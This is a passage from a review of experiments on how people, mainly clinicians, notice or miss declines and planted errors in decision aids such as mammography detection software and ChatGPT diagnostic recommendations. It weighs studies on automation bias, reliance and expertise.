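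One group's average values were 0.03 for the slow estimate, 0.35 for the fast one and a threshold of 31 points. With these values, if both estimates are at 90% when the aid makes an error, the fast one falls to about 59% and the slow one to 87%. The gap is under 31 points, so the person reports the slow estimate, 87%. After a second error, the estimates are 38% and 85%, and the person reports the fast one, 38%. One correct output then raises the fast estimate to 60%, close enough to the slow one that the person goes back to reporting 85%.

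A very low rating may therefore be a brief reaction to two errors in a row, which can happen even when the aid hasn't changed. If errors fall at random, an aid that is always 90% reliable has about a 30% chance of making two consecutive errors at least once in 40 cases. For an aid that has dropped to 80%, the chance is about 75%.

A model that gave equal weight to all the aid's past cases fitted poorly. Someone who learned this way would be slow to notice a decline after a long period of good performance. After 200 cases at 90% and 40 at 70%, they would still estimate the aid's reliability at about 87%. The students gave much more weight to recent cases, which helps them notice changes in reliability but makes their judgments less stable.

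Students also differed a lot in how they learned. For 83% of them, one model fitted clearly better than the others, but the best model varied from student to student. Some students changed their estimates only occasionally, in steps, and others seemed not to learn at all. In the third experiment, reliability fell from 90% to 30%, 50% or 70% for 40 classifications and then recovered. An ideal observer would need about three, six and 19 classifications, respectively, to detect these drops, so every group had enough evidence to notice. Yet in the group whose aid fell only to 70%, a model with no learning fitted best for 47% of the students who had a clear best model.

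That percentage appears to represent only nine of 19 students. The researchers had also told everyone in this experiment that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past, which may have discouraged some from revising their estimates. Others may not have been trying to track its reliability.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) also finds that ratings often stay the same. It reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, they learned whether the AI had been right, then rated how likely it was to be right in future. The rating didn't change in 67.3% of trials. People may have rounded small changes away, so this doesn't prove that they ignored the feedback. Suppose a person's initial belief that an AI is 90% reliable carries as much weight as ten observed cases. Under the paper's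 Bayesian benchmark, one correct output should raise the estimate only to 91%, while an error should lower it to 82%.

Reacting more strongly to errors than to correct outputs is not necessarily a bias. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 people use an aid to recognise pictures they had seen before. Their trust changed more after the aid's failures than after its successes. The ideal observer also reacts more strongly to errors when they are rare. One error shifts the log odds of a drop from 90% to 80% about six times as far as one correct output does. But people also lost more trust after a failure if their own final answer was wrong. The ideal observer would ignore that answer, because the aid's error is the same evidence either way.

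How people compare with the ideal observer also depends on how clear the evidence is and how common changes are. In the main experiment of *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2026), 30 people watched a series of red and blue balls and estimated the probability that the source had switched from mostly red to mostly blue. They overreacted when the colours were a weak clue and switches were rare, and underreacted when the colours were a strong clue and switches were more common. If the same is true of decision aids, users may make many false reports when drops are small and the aid is normally stable, and may react too slowly when a drop is large and the aid changes often. However, the researchers told participants how often the source switched and how strong a clue the colours were, which users of a decision aid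 rarely know.

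## Planting errors in a mammography aid

An ideal observer who learned the correct answer after every case would have detected the change in the 2004 mammography study within about 25 of its 60 cases. The 20 readers had a harder task, because Alberdi and colleagues do not mention anyone telling them the answers. The researchers mainly wanted to know how often a reader goes wrong when the program does. The earlier trial had given them too little data on this, since the program had missed only about 16 cancers in 180 cases. The researchers asked readers about the change in a questionnaire afterwards.

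### How the researchers hid the change

The readers came from three screening centres. Twelve were radiologists, seven were radiographers with training in reading mammograms, and one was a breast clinician. Alberdi and colleagues wanted them to see the new session as a natural continuation of the trial, so they repeated its procedure. Each reader examined the films on a viewer, looked at a paper printout with the program's marks, and chose one of four answers ranging from "recall" to "no recall". The program's developer supplied the new cases. It had produced at least two newer versions of the software since the trial began, so the researchers made sure that the version the readers knew had processed the cases.

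| | Each earlier set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 11–13 | 10 |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong places | 2–5 | 11 |
| Cancers with no marks | 1–2 | 9 |
| Healthy cases with marks | 29–34 | 12 |
| Healthy cases with no marks | 6–11 | 18 |

A set with far more cancers than usual might have changed readers' attitude to the marks, so the researchers added only five to the highest number in the earlier sets, 25, hoping that nobody would notice. They also kept the number of correctly marked cancers nearly the same, so that readers would see the program succeed about as often as before. But the number of cancers it missed rose from about five per set to 20.

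Each reader saw the cases in a different random order, so the program did not get worse at any particular point in the session. A reader could notice the change only by comparing the program's performance with what they remembered from the trial.

The disguise worked less well for the healthy cases. Alberdi and colleagues wrote that the program's specificity was 27%, within the earlier range of 23% to 41%. But in the counts above, taken from their own table, 18 of the 30 healthy cases (60%) had no marks. They acknowledge that the set contained many more unmarked cases than before. The table lists 27, compared with at most 13 in an earlier set.

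Readers could see this without knowing who had cancer. But a program that makes fewer marks may have become worse at finding cancers or better at ignoring healthy tissue, and readers can't tell which from the number of marks alone.

### Decisions with and without the marks

The readers recalled an average of 52% of the women with cancer, and individual results ranged from 27% to 70%. In the earlier trial, readers using the program had recalled 76%. Alberdi and colleagues had not planned a comparison group, but the 52% average was so low that they recruited 19 other readers to look at the same films without the program. Those readers recalled 68% of the women with cancer, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. The next table shows the percentage of correct decisions for each type of case.

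| Program's output | 20 readers with the program | 19 readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for cancers on mammograms with no marks, which readers without the program recalled more than twice as often as readers with it. Two of these cancers were not recalled by any of the 20 readers with the program. Of the 19 readers without it, six recalled one of the two and four recalled the other.

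Readers with the program were also significantly more likely to make the right decision about healthy women whose mammograms had no marks. They may have treated the absence of marks as a sign of health, which would have helped them with these women but caused omission errors with women who had cancer.

### What the readers noticed

Only 10 of the 20 readers completed the final questionnaire, which asked how the new set differed from the earlier ones. Four said the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial, because they thought there were fewer distracting ones. Eight thought the proportion of cancers in the new set was the same or lower, although it was higher. Eight also thought the cases were as easy to read as before or easier, although they were probably harder.

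Alberdi and colleagues conclude that some readers seemed unaware of how many cancers the program had missed. The four answers support that, but they don't show how common it was. The paper does not report what the other six respondents answered about missed cancers. Some may have noticed the decline, thought the program had improved, or left the question blank. Between four and 14 of the 20 readers could have thought the proportion was unchanged, depending on what the 10 who didn't respond believed.

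The five who found the marks more useful correctly saw that there were fewer distracting marks, and took this as an improvement. The number of healthy cases with marks had fallen from at least 29 to 12. The researchers comment that the set also had fewer correct marks on cancers, but that the difference was small (10 cancers marked instead of 11 to 13). These readers had no direct way to see that the program was missing more cancers.

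Judging by the table of decisions, readers could see only part of the decline. The average reader recalled about eight of the 20 women whose cancers the program had missed, and about eight of the 10 whose cancers it had marked. The program had therefore missed about half of the cancers that the average reader caught, although it had missed two-thirds of all 30.

Even the count of eight misses may be too high. A reader may have recalled a woman because of a mark in the wrong place, so that the program appeared to help find a cancer it had missed. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) went back to the paper forms from the earlier trial to see which features readers had marked. They left out 14 cancers that every reader had recalled. For the other 45, about 13.5% of recalls were based on something other than the cancer.

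The questionnaire also had no comparison group. Readers given another ordinary set might have answered similarly, since they too would have been comparing it with sets they had read some time before. The researchers also don't report whether the readers who answered "the same" missed the most cancers, so the study can't show whether noticing was related to performance.

### Other explanations for the gap

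The decisions are stronger evidence than the questionnaire, but they come from different groups of readers. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers at random because they designed the second study in response to the first. They describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with the program were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. If radiologists are better at finding cancers, this difference should have favoured the readers with the program, who did worse.

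Readers with the program also recalled fewer of the cancers it had marked correctly, 81% compared with 90% for readers without it. This difference was not significant and could be chance, but missing marks can't explain it, because these cancers were marked. The group with the program may have been less inclined to recall women in general, which would fit its better results on healthy cases. Subtracting these nine points from the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers leaves 16 points. This is only a rough correction, but it suggests that the missing marks caused less harm than the raw figures imply.

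Some of the cancers may have been invisible on the films. The researchers told six of the most experienced readers from the second group where each cancer was and asked them to look again. From their answers, the researchers concluded that six of the 30 cancers were probably undetectable. The program had left four of these six unmarked and marked the other two only in the wrong places.

With these six excluded, readers recalled 61% of the women with cancer when they had the program and 73% when they did not. For unmarked cancers, the figures were 33% and 54%. Both differences were significant. Invisible cancers therefore explain part of the low sensitivity in both groups, but little of the difference between them. But only five unmarked cancers remained, so the second comparison depends heavily on those five women's films.

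The two cancers that nobody using the program recalled were among the six. Some readers without the program recalled women whose cancers were invisible, perhaps because something else on the film looked suspicious, as often happened in the earlier trial.

The high proportion of cancers is a weaker objection. Both groups saw the same films, so it can't easily explain why one group did worse, even though readers may behave differently with such a set than in a clinic. It matters more for estimating how much harm a similar decline would do in practice. In the new set, a third of the unmarked mammograms came from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, so almost all unmarked mammograms come from healthy women, and it is far more reasonable for readers to take some reassurance from the absence of marks.

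No group read the set knowing that the program had become worse. The study shows that readers did badly with a poor aid, but not how much of the harm came from keeping the change secret.

### Testing the same readers more than once

*Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng, 2001) reports an experiment in which seven radiologists read digitised mammograms from 120 cases in five display modes. Because the same people read the same cases with and without the aid, differences between groups can't explain the result. One mode had no cues. In the other four, a computer program cued either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and made an average of either 0.5 or 2.0 false cues per image. The cases contained 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. The program therefore missed about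 10 of the 95 abnormalities at the 90% setting and nearly half of them at the 50% setting.

The radiologists performed better with the most accurate cues than with no cues, but their performance fell as the cues became less accurate. False cues did more harm to the detection of masses, while missing cues did more harm to the detection of microcalcifications. When cues were less sensitive and less specific, the radiologists also missed significantly more abnormalities in areas without cues. The trends were the same for all seven radiologists.

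It is unclear whether the change was covert, because Zheng's abstract leaves out what the radiologists knew about the accuracy of the cues. Even if nobody had told them, they could hardly have missed a fourfold increase in false cues on the images. A fall in sensitivity would have been harder to notice. The abstract gives only detection results, which don't show whether the radiologists judged some modes to be less reliable.

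In a later paper from the same group, *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses* (2004), Zheng, Swensson and colleagues concentrate on masses. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues cite it in a handbook chapter, *Computer Aided Detection*, as further evidence that readers become less able to detect cancers the program has not marked. But Poller, Zheng and colleagues describe one reader who, in the same five display modes, ignored every cued region and looked for abnormalities only elsewhere.

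In a more recent experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), 10 readers from the British screening programme read 60 cases unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

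For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, or from about 10 of the 14 women recalled to between five and six. This supports the 2004 result with newer software and without that study's unmatched groups. Everyone read the cases unaided first, so the order could have affected the results, but remembering a case should have made the cancer easier to find the second time.

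Readers recalled fewer of the wrongly marked healthy women when they could see the AI's marks. They correctly cleared 39% of these women with the AI, compared with 21% unaided. One reason may be the suspicion score, from 0 to 100, that the AI attached to each marked region. It displayed every region with a score of at least 10. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram with two marks scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the 10 readers marked a suspicious area on it unaided, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them, even though the researchers classified the marks as errors.

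Alternatively, readers may have been less willing overall to recall women in the second round, which would explain both the improvement on healthy women and some of the fall in sensitivity. The readers also had limited experience of using AI (Hall 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*), so they had little earlier performance to compare the aid's with. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether readers follow wrong outputs than about whether they notice a decline.

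### Why a missing mark misleads

A reader may overlook an unmarked cancer because they search a film less carefully when it has no marks. They may also see the cancer, be unsure what it is, and dismiss it because the program has not marked it. The program's labelling warned against such dismissals, but Alberdi and colleagues cite observations of readers who used marks, and their absence, to help them decide about features they had already seen. One reader said of a difficult case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go".

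The chapter suggests that the program could also affect a reader's decision without changing their mind. A reader who knows the program will offer a second opinion may be less cautious in their first reading and let doubtful cases pass. If the program then marks nothing, the case stays at "no recall". The reader would have followed the instruction to look at the film first, and might honestly say that the marks had not influenced them.

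The 2008 analysis of individual features found signs that the program both reduced detection and changed how readers interpreted features. The expert radiologist had identified 82 cancerous features in the 45 less obvious cases, and the program had correctly marked 48 of them. Readers were more likely to examine the marked features, and to think them malignant, when they could see the marks. They were less likely to detect the unmarked features when using the program than when reading unaided. The program had made these errors itself in the original trial, and Alberdi and colleagues planted none for this analysis.

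Taib and colleagues tracked readers' eyes to test whether they searched less when using the AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. The difference was statistically significant but small, amounting to less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Such a small reduction is unlikely to account for all of a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Readers may have searched slightly less and also dismissed some of what they saw, although fixation rates alone can't show what they were thinking.

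When readers dismiss a cancer because the program didn't mark it, they think the woman is healthy and the program was right, so the omission error also makes the program look more reliable.

### Skill and experience

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the earlier trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. They found signs that the best readers were the least safe with a faulty aid, even though they are the most able to find a cancer without it. The trial's 50 readers had judged every case both with and without the program, and the original researchers had found no evidence that it affected able and less able readers differently.

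The reanalysis measured a cancer's difficulty by the proportion of readers who missed it when unaided. It measured a reader's discriminating ability by adding their unaided sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1. A reader who recalled women regardless of whether they had cancer would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then used logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes-or-no result, to estimate how likely a reader of a given ability was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without the program. The difference between the two probabilities was the program's estimated impact.

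The estimates suggested a dividing line at an ability of 0.65. For the 44 readers below it, the program raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six readers above it, the program lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). That is about 32 more correct recalls out of 1,980 decisions for the first group and 13 fewer out of 90 for the second. Averaging over all readers and cancers would largely hide both effects.

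According to the reanalysis, the program correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones, where readers most needed help. A missing mark on a harder cancer could mislead a good reader who would have recalled the cancer unaided, but not a reader who would have missed it anyway.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The evidence of harm comes from six readers, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoff after seeing where the effect appeared. The effect was not significant when they analysed cancers the program had marked correctly separately from those it had not. They also identified the six best readers from the same unaided results used in the comparison. Some of those readers had probably been lucky and would have done somewhat worse on a second reading, with or without the program. The researchers think this probably matters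 little, because ability was not significantly related to sensitivity. But that relationship narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08), so luck could still account for some of the fall.

Experience did give radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 27 radiologists to place 50 mammograms in BI-RADS categories, a standard scale on which low numbers mean benign findings and high numbers mean suspected cancer. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the AI credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

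| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists correctly classified between five and six of the 12 wrongly labelled mammograms, compared with two or three for the inexperienced group. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow suggestions that were too high. In screening, a reader who followed such a suggestion might recall a healthy woman, which would be a commission error.

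These figures do not fully isolate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because all 27 radiologists had the AI and the two columns refer to different mammograms. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to classify, the radiologists would have made more mistakes on them anyway. The same problem arises in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in which trainee doctors received deliberately wrong AI interpretations of breast images. Its researchers counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, although some trainees might have chosen that answer without help.

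The results for experience don't necessarily contradict the 2013 reanalysis. Experienced readers don't always have high discriminating ability, and the aids worked differently. The simulated AI proposed a complete answer, which an inexperienced reader could adopt. The older program only pointed to places on the film, and its failures could make readers miss cancers they would otherwise have found.

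Of the newer experiments, the one with the simulated AI comes closest to testing whether radiologists notice a decline, because the AI's reliability fell from 100% in the first 10 cases to 70% in the next 40. An AI that was 70% reliable from the start would get its first 10 suggestions right only about 3% of the time, so readers who recognised that those suggestions were right had reason to expect more than 70% reliability. Dratsch and colleagues also measured how accurate readers thought the AI was, but the percentages above measure only how often readers classified mammograms correctly, not what they concluded about the AI.

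Some radiologists may start out suspicious. In a 2023 pilot study with another simulated AI, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, the researchers recorded participants' experience with earlier programs because a senior radiologist had told them that many colleagues had had bad experiences. But Paola Clauser, a breast imaging specialist at the Medical University of Vienna, warns in an editorial quoted by Hall that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI might overlook a change after a software update. To catch such changes, she proposes that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

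## Planting wrong advice in other medical diagnoses

In other fields of medicine, researchers usually test a faulty aid by having clinicians judge a series of cases in one session, with correct advice on some cases and deliberately wrong advice on others. The clinicians often give an opinion before they see the advice and a final answer afterwards.

*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* reports a 2021 pilot study in which 50 general practitioners judged skin lesions with the help of a fictitious AI. When the AI was right about everyday cases, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. When it was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct choices of what to do next by 29.

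The first opinion gives each case its own baseline. If a GP calls a lesion malignant and then switches after seeing the AI's wrong advice that it is benign, the switch is very probably a commission error. Without a first opinion, researchers can still compare people who got right and wrong advice on the same case, but the difference combines the benefit of the right advice with the harm of the wrong advice. However, people who give an opinion first may defend it more than they would in a clinic where the advice is already on the screen.

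This design measures how often people follow wrong advice, but usually not whether they realise that the aid is poor. The wrong advice is scattered through the session, so there is no drop in quality to notice. A GP who accepts a wrong diagnosis has no reason to think less of the AI. In the pilot study, the GPs' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points after wrong advice.

If people become warier of advice after early errors, that may be a sign that they noticed the errors. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review, describes research on physicians who received right and wrong diagnostic suggestions in different orders. The order did not affect how readily they accepted later suggestions. They may still have noticed the errors and thought less of the source, but accepted its suggestions as readily as before.

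### Wrong advice about chest X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians in the United States and Canada eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. The group consisted of 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine physicians, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong and came with plausible but false findings to support them.

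Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from "CHEST-AI", a well-trained model, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist called Dr. S. Johnson. They described both sources' records as "on par with experts in the field". The participants therefore had reason to expect good advice and no warning that some of it was wrong.

The computer randomly chose which two cases came with wrong advice for each participant, so the same X-rays appeared with right advice for some participants and wrong advice for others. This avoids a weakness of the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which the wrong suggestions may have fallen on harder cases. But nobody read the X-rays without advice, so the experiment can't show how much worse participants did with wrong advice than with none.

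Participants could accept the suggested diagnosis, accept it with a small change, or reject it and propose another. The researchers counted every rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever the participant proposed instead, so "accuracy" on these cases is the share of wrong advice that people rejected. Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and other physicians' accuracy was about 38 points lower.

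| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |
| Share of wrong diagnoses rejected (calculated) | 50% | 38% |
| Share of right diagnoses accepted (calculated) | about 90% | about 75% |

The calculated rows are derived from the rows above them and the accuracy gaps. In those rows, the less specialised physicians accepted more of the wrong advice than the radiologists did and less of the right advice, so they did not simply agree with everything.

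Unlike most experiments of this kind, this one also asked participants to judge the quality of the advice. After each case, they rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. On the four ratings combined, radiologists rated wrong advice about one point lower than right advice, and the other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower. Both groups could therefore tell to some extent when advice was poor, even though they often accepted it.

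The questions about trust and future use concern the source as a whole, so answers to them over the eight cases could have shown whether anyone's opinion of the aid fell. But the paper reports only the combined rating, not whether it changed over the session. Lower ratings also did not always go with less reliance, since radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when it supposedly came from an AI but followed it just as often.

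Eight cases would not have been enough to show that the source was poor, even to a participant who knew all the correct diagnoses. Suppose this participant took "on par with experts" to mean right 90% of the time, but thought it equally likely that the source was right only 75% of the time. Two errors in eight cases would raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to about 68%. A source that was right 90% of the time would make at least two errors in eight cases about 19% of the time.

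### Planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations

A language model can argue for a diagnosis, which gives a physician more to react to than a single label. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional reference material and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a version of OpenAI's chatbot.

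The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to spot them.

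All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, so they had good reason to know that ChatGPT can be wrong. It is less clear what the researchers told them about this session. According to the registration, the cases came in random order "to prevent detection patterns", which suggests that the researchers wanted the errors to stay hidden. But the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists only the people who graded the answers as blinded. An earlier public registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), also stated before the trial that some recommendations would contain deliberate flaws, so a physician who looked the trial up could have found out.

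Physicians given unmodified recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the accuracy of their top diagnosis, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

The reasoning score covered the physicians' three leading diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and their proposed next steps. In the first registration, the most likely diagnosis earned at most two points, the same as a single completely correct answer about the evidence. In a later registry entry by the Lahore University of Management Sciences, the most likely diagnosis earns up to 18 points and each correct finding earns one. Under that weighting, a physician who reasoned carefully but reached the wrong diagnosis would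 have scored badly, so the reasoning score is mostly a second measure of the final diagnosis.

The average also understates the drop on the flawed cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the 14-point difference overall means an average difference of about 28 points on the three with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% never saw its advice, the drop among those who did would be about 40 points.

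These calculations assume that the errors did not lower physicians' scores on the unflawed cases, which may be false. Physicians who realised that ChatGPT was giving them bad advice might have started to ignore its good advice too, which would have lowered those scores. Separate scores for flawed and unflawed cases could therefore help show whether physicians noticed the errors, but the published abstract combines them. The registrations list no question about how reliable the physicians thought ChatGPT was.

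In principle, six cases were enough to notice that ChatGPT was less reliable than expected. If a physician initially thought it equally likely that ChatGPT was right 90% of the time or only half the time, recognising all three errors would have raised the odds of the lower figure to about 21 to 1. If the physician mistook one error for a correct answer, the odds would have reached only 2.4 to 1. A physician who missed two errors would have seen one failure in six, and become more confident that ChatGPT was right 90% of the time.

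### A trial with warning lights

In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) recruited 72 physicians with AI training and used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The basic task was the same, with six cases, optional recommendations and deliberate errors in three, but this time both groups received the errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation. Each rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families.

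The group with the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial had no group with error-free recommendations, so it can't show how much harm the errors did or how much of that harm the ratings prevented. Comparing the 7.6-point difference with the 14-point loss in 2025 would be unreliable because the physicians and the model were different.

A warning light can help a physician reject a wrong recommendation without changing their opinion of ChatGPT. The benchmark figure may even have made physicians less likely to notice that the aid was worse than usual, because it described ChatGPT's usual performance, while the version they used had errors in half of its recommendations. A physician who saw several warnings might have concluded that this set of recommendations was unusually bad, but the only published result is the reasoning score, which doesn't show whether any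 did.

This kind of warning may also work better on planted errors than on natural ones. If the researchers insert a mistake into one model's recommendation, there is no particular reason for three other models to share it. When a model errs because a case is misleading, the others may make the same mistake and rate the wrong answer highly.

### Explanations and citations

An explanation could help a physician spot a wrong recommendation by giving them something to check. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study in 2023, using systematically biased models, which make errors in a regular pattern instead of at random. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and pictures explaining the model's output did not remove the effect.

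In theory, a systematic bias should be easier to notice than scattered errors. Suppose an aid is right about 90% of patients but always wrong about one type of patient. A clinician who considers those patients separately would see the aid get the first two wrong every time, whereas at its usual 10% error rate that would happen only 1% of the time. But a clinician who keeps only a general impression of the aid would see nothing unusual. To help, an explanation of the aid's advice would have to draw attention to the right group of patients, and highlighting part of an image may not do that.

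Other results suggest that explanations offer only weak protection. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* cites an experiment with a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. In the paper's own experiment on prescribing, several users remarked that the factors the AI listed as important did not seem physiologically plausible. Such comments show something closer to noticing than a count of accepted recommendations does, because they are about how the aid works and could also apply to its next output.

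Citations differ from other explanations because the reader can compare the source with the claim. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an aid that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a question and cites its sources. The participants were 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions, saw CORA's answer, judged whether each citation supported it, and gave a final answer. The researchers planted no errors, but CORA's own answers were wrong in about one in eight of the 736 decisions (calculated from the paper's counts).

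CORA raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, though, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The physicians chose these ratings themselves, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Someone already half persuaded by a wrong answer may read its sources more generously. The interval for the 8 of 23 is also wide, from about 17% to 53%. Still, the physicians checked each citation because they were told to, which is probably more than most would do at work. They nonetheless changed 15 right answers to wrong ones that seemed to have support.

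### Resisting wrong advice and refusing right advice

Someone who ignores an aid completely will never follow its errors, but will also gain nothing from it. Studies that record people's answers before they see the advice can therefore report two results. Relative AI reliance is how often people correct their own mistake after right advice, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a right answer after wrong advice.

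*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* calculates both from a dermatology experiment that Küper and colleagues published in 2025. The 223 participants had an average of 15.5 years of experience in dermatology. Each made 24 judgments, five of them with misleading AI advice. On those five, they were right 51.0% of the time before seeing the advice and 43.9% afterwards, a fall of 7.1 percentage points (95% interval 5.3 to 9.0).

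That is a small loss compared with the 24 points in the GP pilot, because these participants rarely changed their minds. They kept a right answer against wrong advice about 85% of the time, but corrected a wrong answer after right advice only 10% of the time. In another experiment analysed in the same paper, 244 non-experts made 24 judgments about art, again with five misleading recommendations. Their accuracy on those five fell from 51.2% to 34.0%. The next table adds the results for CORA.

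| Task | Corrected own error after right advice | Kept right answer after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Art, 244 non-experts | 31% | 67% |
| Dermatology, 223 professionals | 10% | 85% |
| CORA, no citation judged supportive | 34% | 92% |
| CORA, at least one citation judged supportive | 77% | 35% |

The dermatology professionals usually resisted wrong advice, but they resisted right advice slightly more often. They abandoned 15% of their right answers after wrong advice and 10% of their wrong answers after right advice. These averages provide no evidence that the professionals could tell good advice from bad, and they may have resisted wrong advice because they tended to keep their first answer.

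The art participants did not seem to tell good advice from bad either; their corresponding figures were 33% and 31%. The physicians who used CORA did better when they thought no citation supported its answer. They abandoned 8% of their right answers and 34% of their wrong ones. The comparison is rough, because the cases with wrong advice may have been harder or the wrong advice unusually plausible.

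In the art experiment, people who did better on the five misleading cases tended to do worse on the 19 cases where the advice was right (correlation −0.42), and this link was weaker in dermatology. Physicians may also fail to use good advice when nobody has planted any errors. *AI Consilium* describes a 2024 trial in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly on its own.

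### How far expertise protects

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment were better than the other physicians at telling good advice from bad. They accepted about 90% of correct diagnoses and 50% of wrong ones, while the others accepted about 75% and 62%. But more than a quarter of the radiologists accepted both wrong diagnoses. Radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate overall, but none of the characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice.

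Gaube and colleagues cite a 2020 skin cancer recognition study by Tschandl and colleagues as evidence that less experienced physicians are more susceptible to wrong advice. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a systematic review, cites the same study as evidence that a good aid helps, because clinicians with AI support were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, which fits the results for inexperienced radiologists in mammography.

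Expertise seems to help mainly when the expert could have found the right answer alone. In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong advice was especially harmful in two cases with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a similar pattern in pathology, where an AI assistant improved readers' performance overall but led them to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases. The dermatology professionals had many years of experience, but before they saw any advice, they were right about only half of the misleading cases.

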